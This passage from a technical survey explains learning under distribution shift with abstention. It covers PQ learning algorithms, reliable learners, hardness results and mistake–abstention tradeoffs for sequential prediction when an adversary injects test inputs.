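To see where √η comes from, let η = 0.02 and let C contain the classifiers that output 1 on exactly one input. In training, ten inputs each have probability 1%, an eleventh has the remaining 90%, and all labels are 0. The target f outputs 1 on one of the ten, so it is wrong on 1% of training examples, within the allowed 2%. The test inputs are spread evenly over the ten and labeled by f. The learner cannot tell from the training data which of the ten has label 1. Abstaining on all ten means making no prediction on 10% of ordinary inputs, while predicting 0 on all ten is wrong on 10% of test inputs and predicting 1 is wrong on 90%. The term η′ is needed because if a fraction η′ of the labels at a single test input are wrong, no prediction there can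 have a lower error.

Massart noise does less damage because ERM disagrees with f on far fewer than 2ηn training inputs. In the worked case with η = 0.2, the first step of the two-step proof limits the disagreements to 474 out of 100,000. We can use this limit in the argument above without relabelling. With Λ = 20 and ε = 0.105, test error and wrongful abstention are each at most about 20%. With 1.5 million noisy training examples and as many test inputs, both fall below 6%. Relabelling would give roughly the same guarantee for the original 100,000 examples, but it would need 15 billion extra examples.

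### How hard the computation is

Rejectron needs ERM even when every training label is correct, because there may be no classifier in C that fits the deliberately reversed labels in its artificial data set. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, replace ERM with a reliable learner, which almost never makes one kind of mistake, such as outputting 1 when the label is 0, and makes nearly as few of the other kind as that constraint allows.

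The Slice-and-Dice algorithm first trains a classifier c on the clean data, then separates the inputs that c labels 0 from those it labels 1. Among the inputs that c labels 0, it keeps the correct labels of the training inputs, which are nearly all 0, and gives every test input the label 1. A reliable learner then finds a region that contains many test inputs but almost no training inputs with label 0. The learner abstains on this region and repeats the search.

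The target f is always a suitable answer to this search, because it outputs 0 on every training input with label 0, and 1 on exactly those test inputs that c wrongly labels 0. So the reliable learner finds test inputs to remove as long as c is wrong on many of those that remain. Kalai and Kanade also prove the converse, that any efficient PQ learner yields an efficient reliable learner, so the two problems are equally hard up to polynomial factors.

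Some classes are easy to learn with random label noise but hard with hostile test inputs, and others are the reverse. Parity functions are believed to be hard to learn from noisy labels, but they are easy to learn with hostile test inputs if the training labels are clean. Each training example gives a linear equation, and the learner predicts the labels that these equations determine and abstains on all other inputs. Conjunctions are easy to learn when labels are flipped at random, but an efficient PQ learner for them could be used to learn DNF formulas efficiently. A DNF formula outputs 1 if at least one of several conjunctions does, and whether an efficient algorithm can learn such formulas even from clean data has been an open question since Valiant's 1984 paper.

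Letting the learner reject the whole test set does not make the problem easier in general. In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) turn any efficient learner in this coarse model into an efficient PQ learner. When the coarse learner rejects a test set, it has detected a difference between the training and test distributions. Their method amplifies this weak signal to find regions that contain mostly test inputs, and the new learner abstains there. Learning halfspaces is therefore as hard in the coarse model as in PQ learning, where evidence suggests that no efficient algorithm exists. They avoid this obstacle by letting the learner request labels for inputs it chooses before it sees the test set. It can then learn halfspaces efficiently under any training and test distributions.

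Another way around it is to restrict the training distribution. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan, 2024) gave the first PQ learners for halfspaces and several other classes whose running time is not exponential in the dimension, assuming Gaussian or uniform training inputs. The learner looks for a low-degree polynomial whose average square is much larger on the test inputs than under the training distribution, and abstains where that polynomial is large, since training inputs rarely fall there. Earlier learners that could reject a whole test set sometimes did so after a tiny change in distribution. The same technique gives versions that tolerate a change of order ε.

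*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, May 2026) extended this approach to DNF formulas with s conjunctions over k uniformly distributed attributes, reducing the running time from roughly k^√s to k^O(log² s). It still uses polynomials to find suspicious regions, but compares the polynomials' averages separately on the inputs that the learned classifier labels 0 and those it labels 1.

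Their error bound is tighter than Rejectron's for the classes and distributions it covers. Suppose the classifier in C with the lowest total error is wrong on 1% of labels in both training and testing. If the learner may abstain on 14.1% of ordinary inputs, its test error is at most 15.1% plus ε. Rejectron's corresponding limits are 57% and 31%.

### When hostile inputs arrive one at a time

Rejectron needs the complete test set before deciding where to abstain. In a sequential model that Surbhi Goel and coauthors introduced in 2023, the learner receives T inputs one at a time and either classifies each or abstains. Some inputs are drawn from D and others come from the adversary, but the learner is never told which. After each decision, it sees the correct label. Every mistake counts against the learner, but an abstention does so only if the input came from D.

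Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, give the example of speculative execution, where a system guesses which way a program will branch and starts work early. A wrong guess wastes work, while waiting loses the speed-up, though that loss matters only for ordinary programs.

If the learner knows D, it can do very well. Blanchard and colleagues consider the classifiers that fit all the labels so far, and let ρₖ be the probability that they shatter k fresh draws from D. For a chosen β > 0, they track the sum

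ρ₀ + βρ₁ + β²ρ₂ + … + β^d·ρ_d.

For each new input, the learner calculates what this sum would become under each label. If both values would stay large, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label with the larger value, so a mistake reduces the sum to at most 3/4 of its previous value. The sum starts at no more than (1 + β)^d and never drops below 1, because ρ₀ is always 1. The learner therefore makes at most d·ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3) mistakes, and it wrongly abstains at most 2T/β times on average. With d = 10 and β = T = 100,000, these bounds are 400 mistakes and an average of two wrongful abstentions. The earlier algorithm, which *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) also describes, considered one value of k at a time, and its mistake bound grew with d² rather than d.

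When the learner does not know D, the best general bound again involves a square root. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first guarantee for every class of finite VC dimension, with both costs growing roughly as T^(3/4). In November 2026, Blanchard and colleagues improved this to order √(dT) and proved that no learner can do better in general. Dividing by T gives √(d/T), which matches Rejectron's bound except for the logarithm in the latter.

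The result assumes that the adversary fixes its inputs and their positions in the sequence before the first round. The clean inputs are then exchangeable, which is the only property of them that the proof uses. An adversary who reacts to earlier clean inputs and to the learner's choices can break this exchangeability. Blanchard and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for this case, but only for classes with additional structure, such as halfspaces. Yu and Blanchard left open whether every class of finite VC dimension is learnable against such an adversary.
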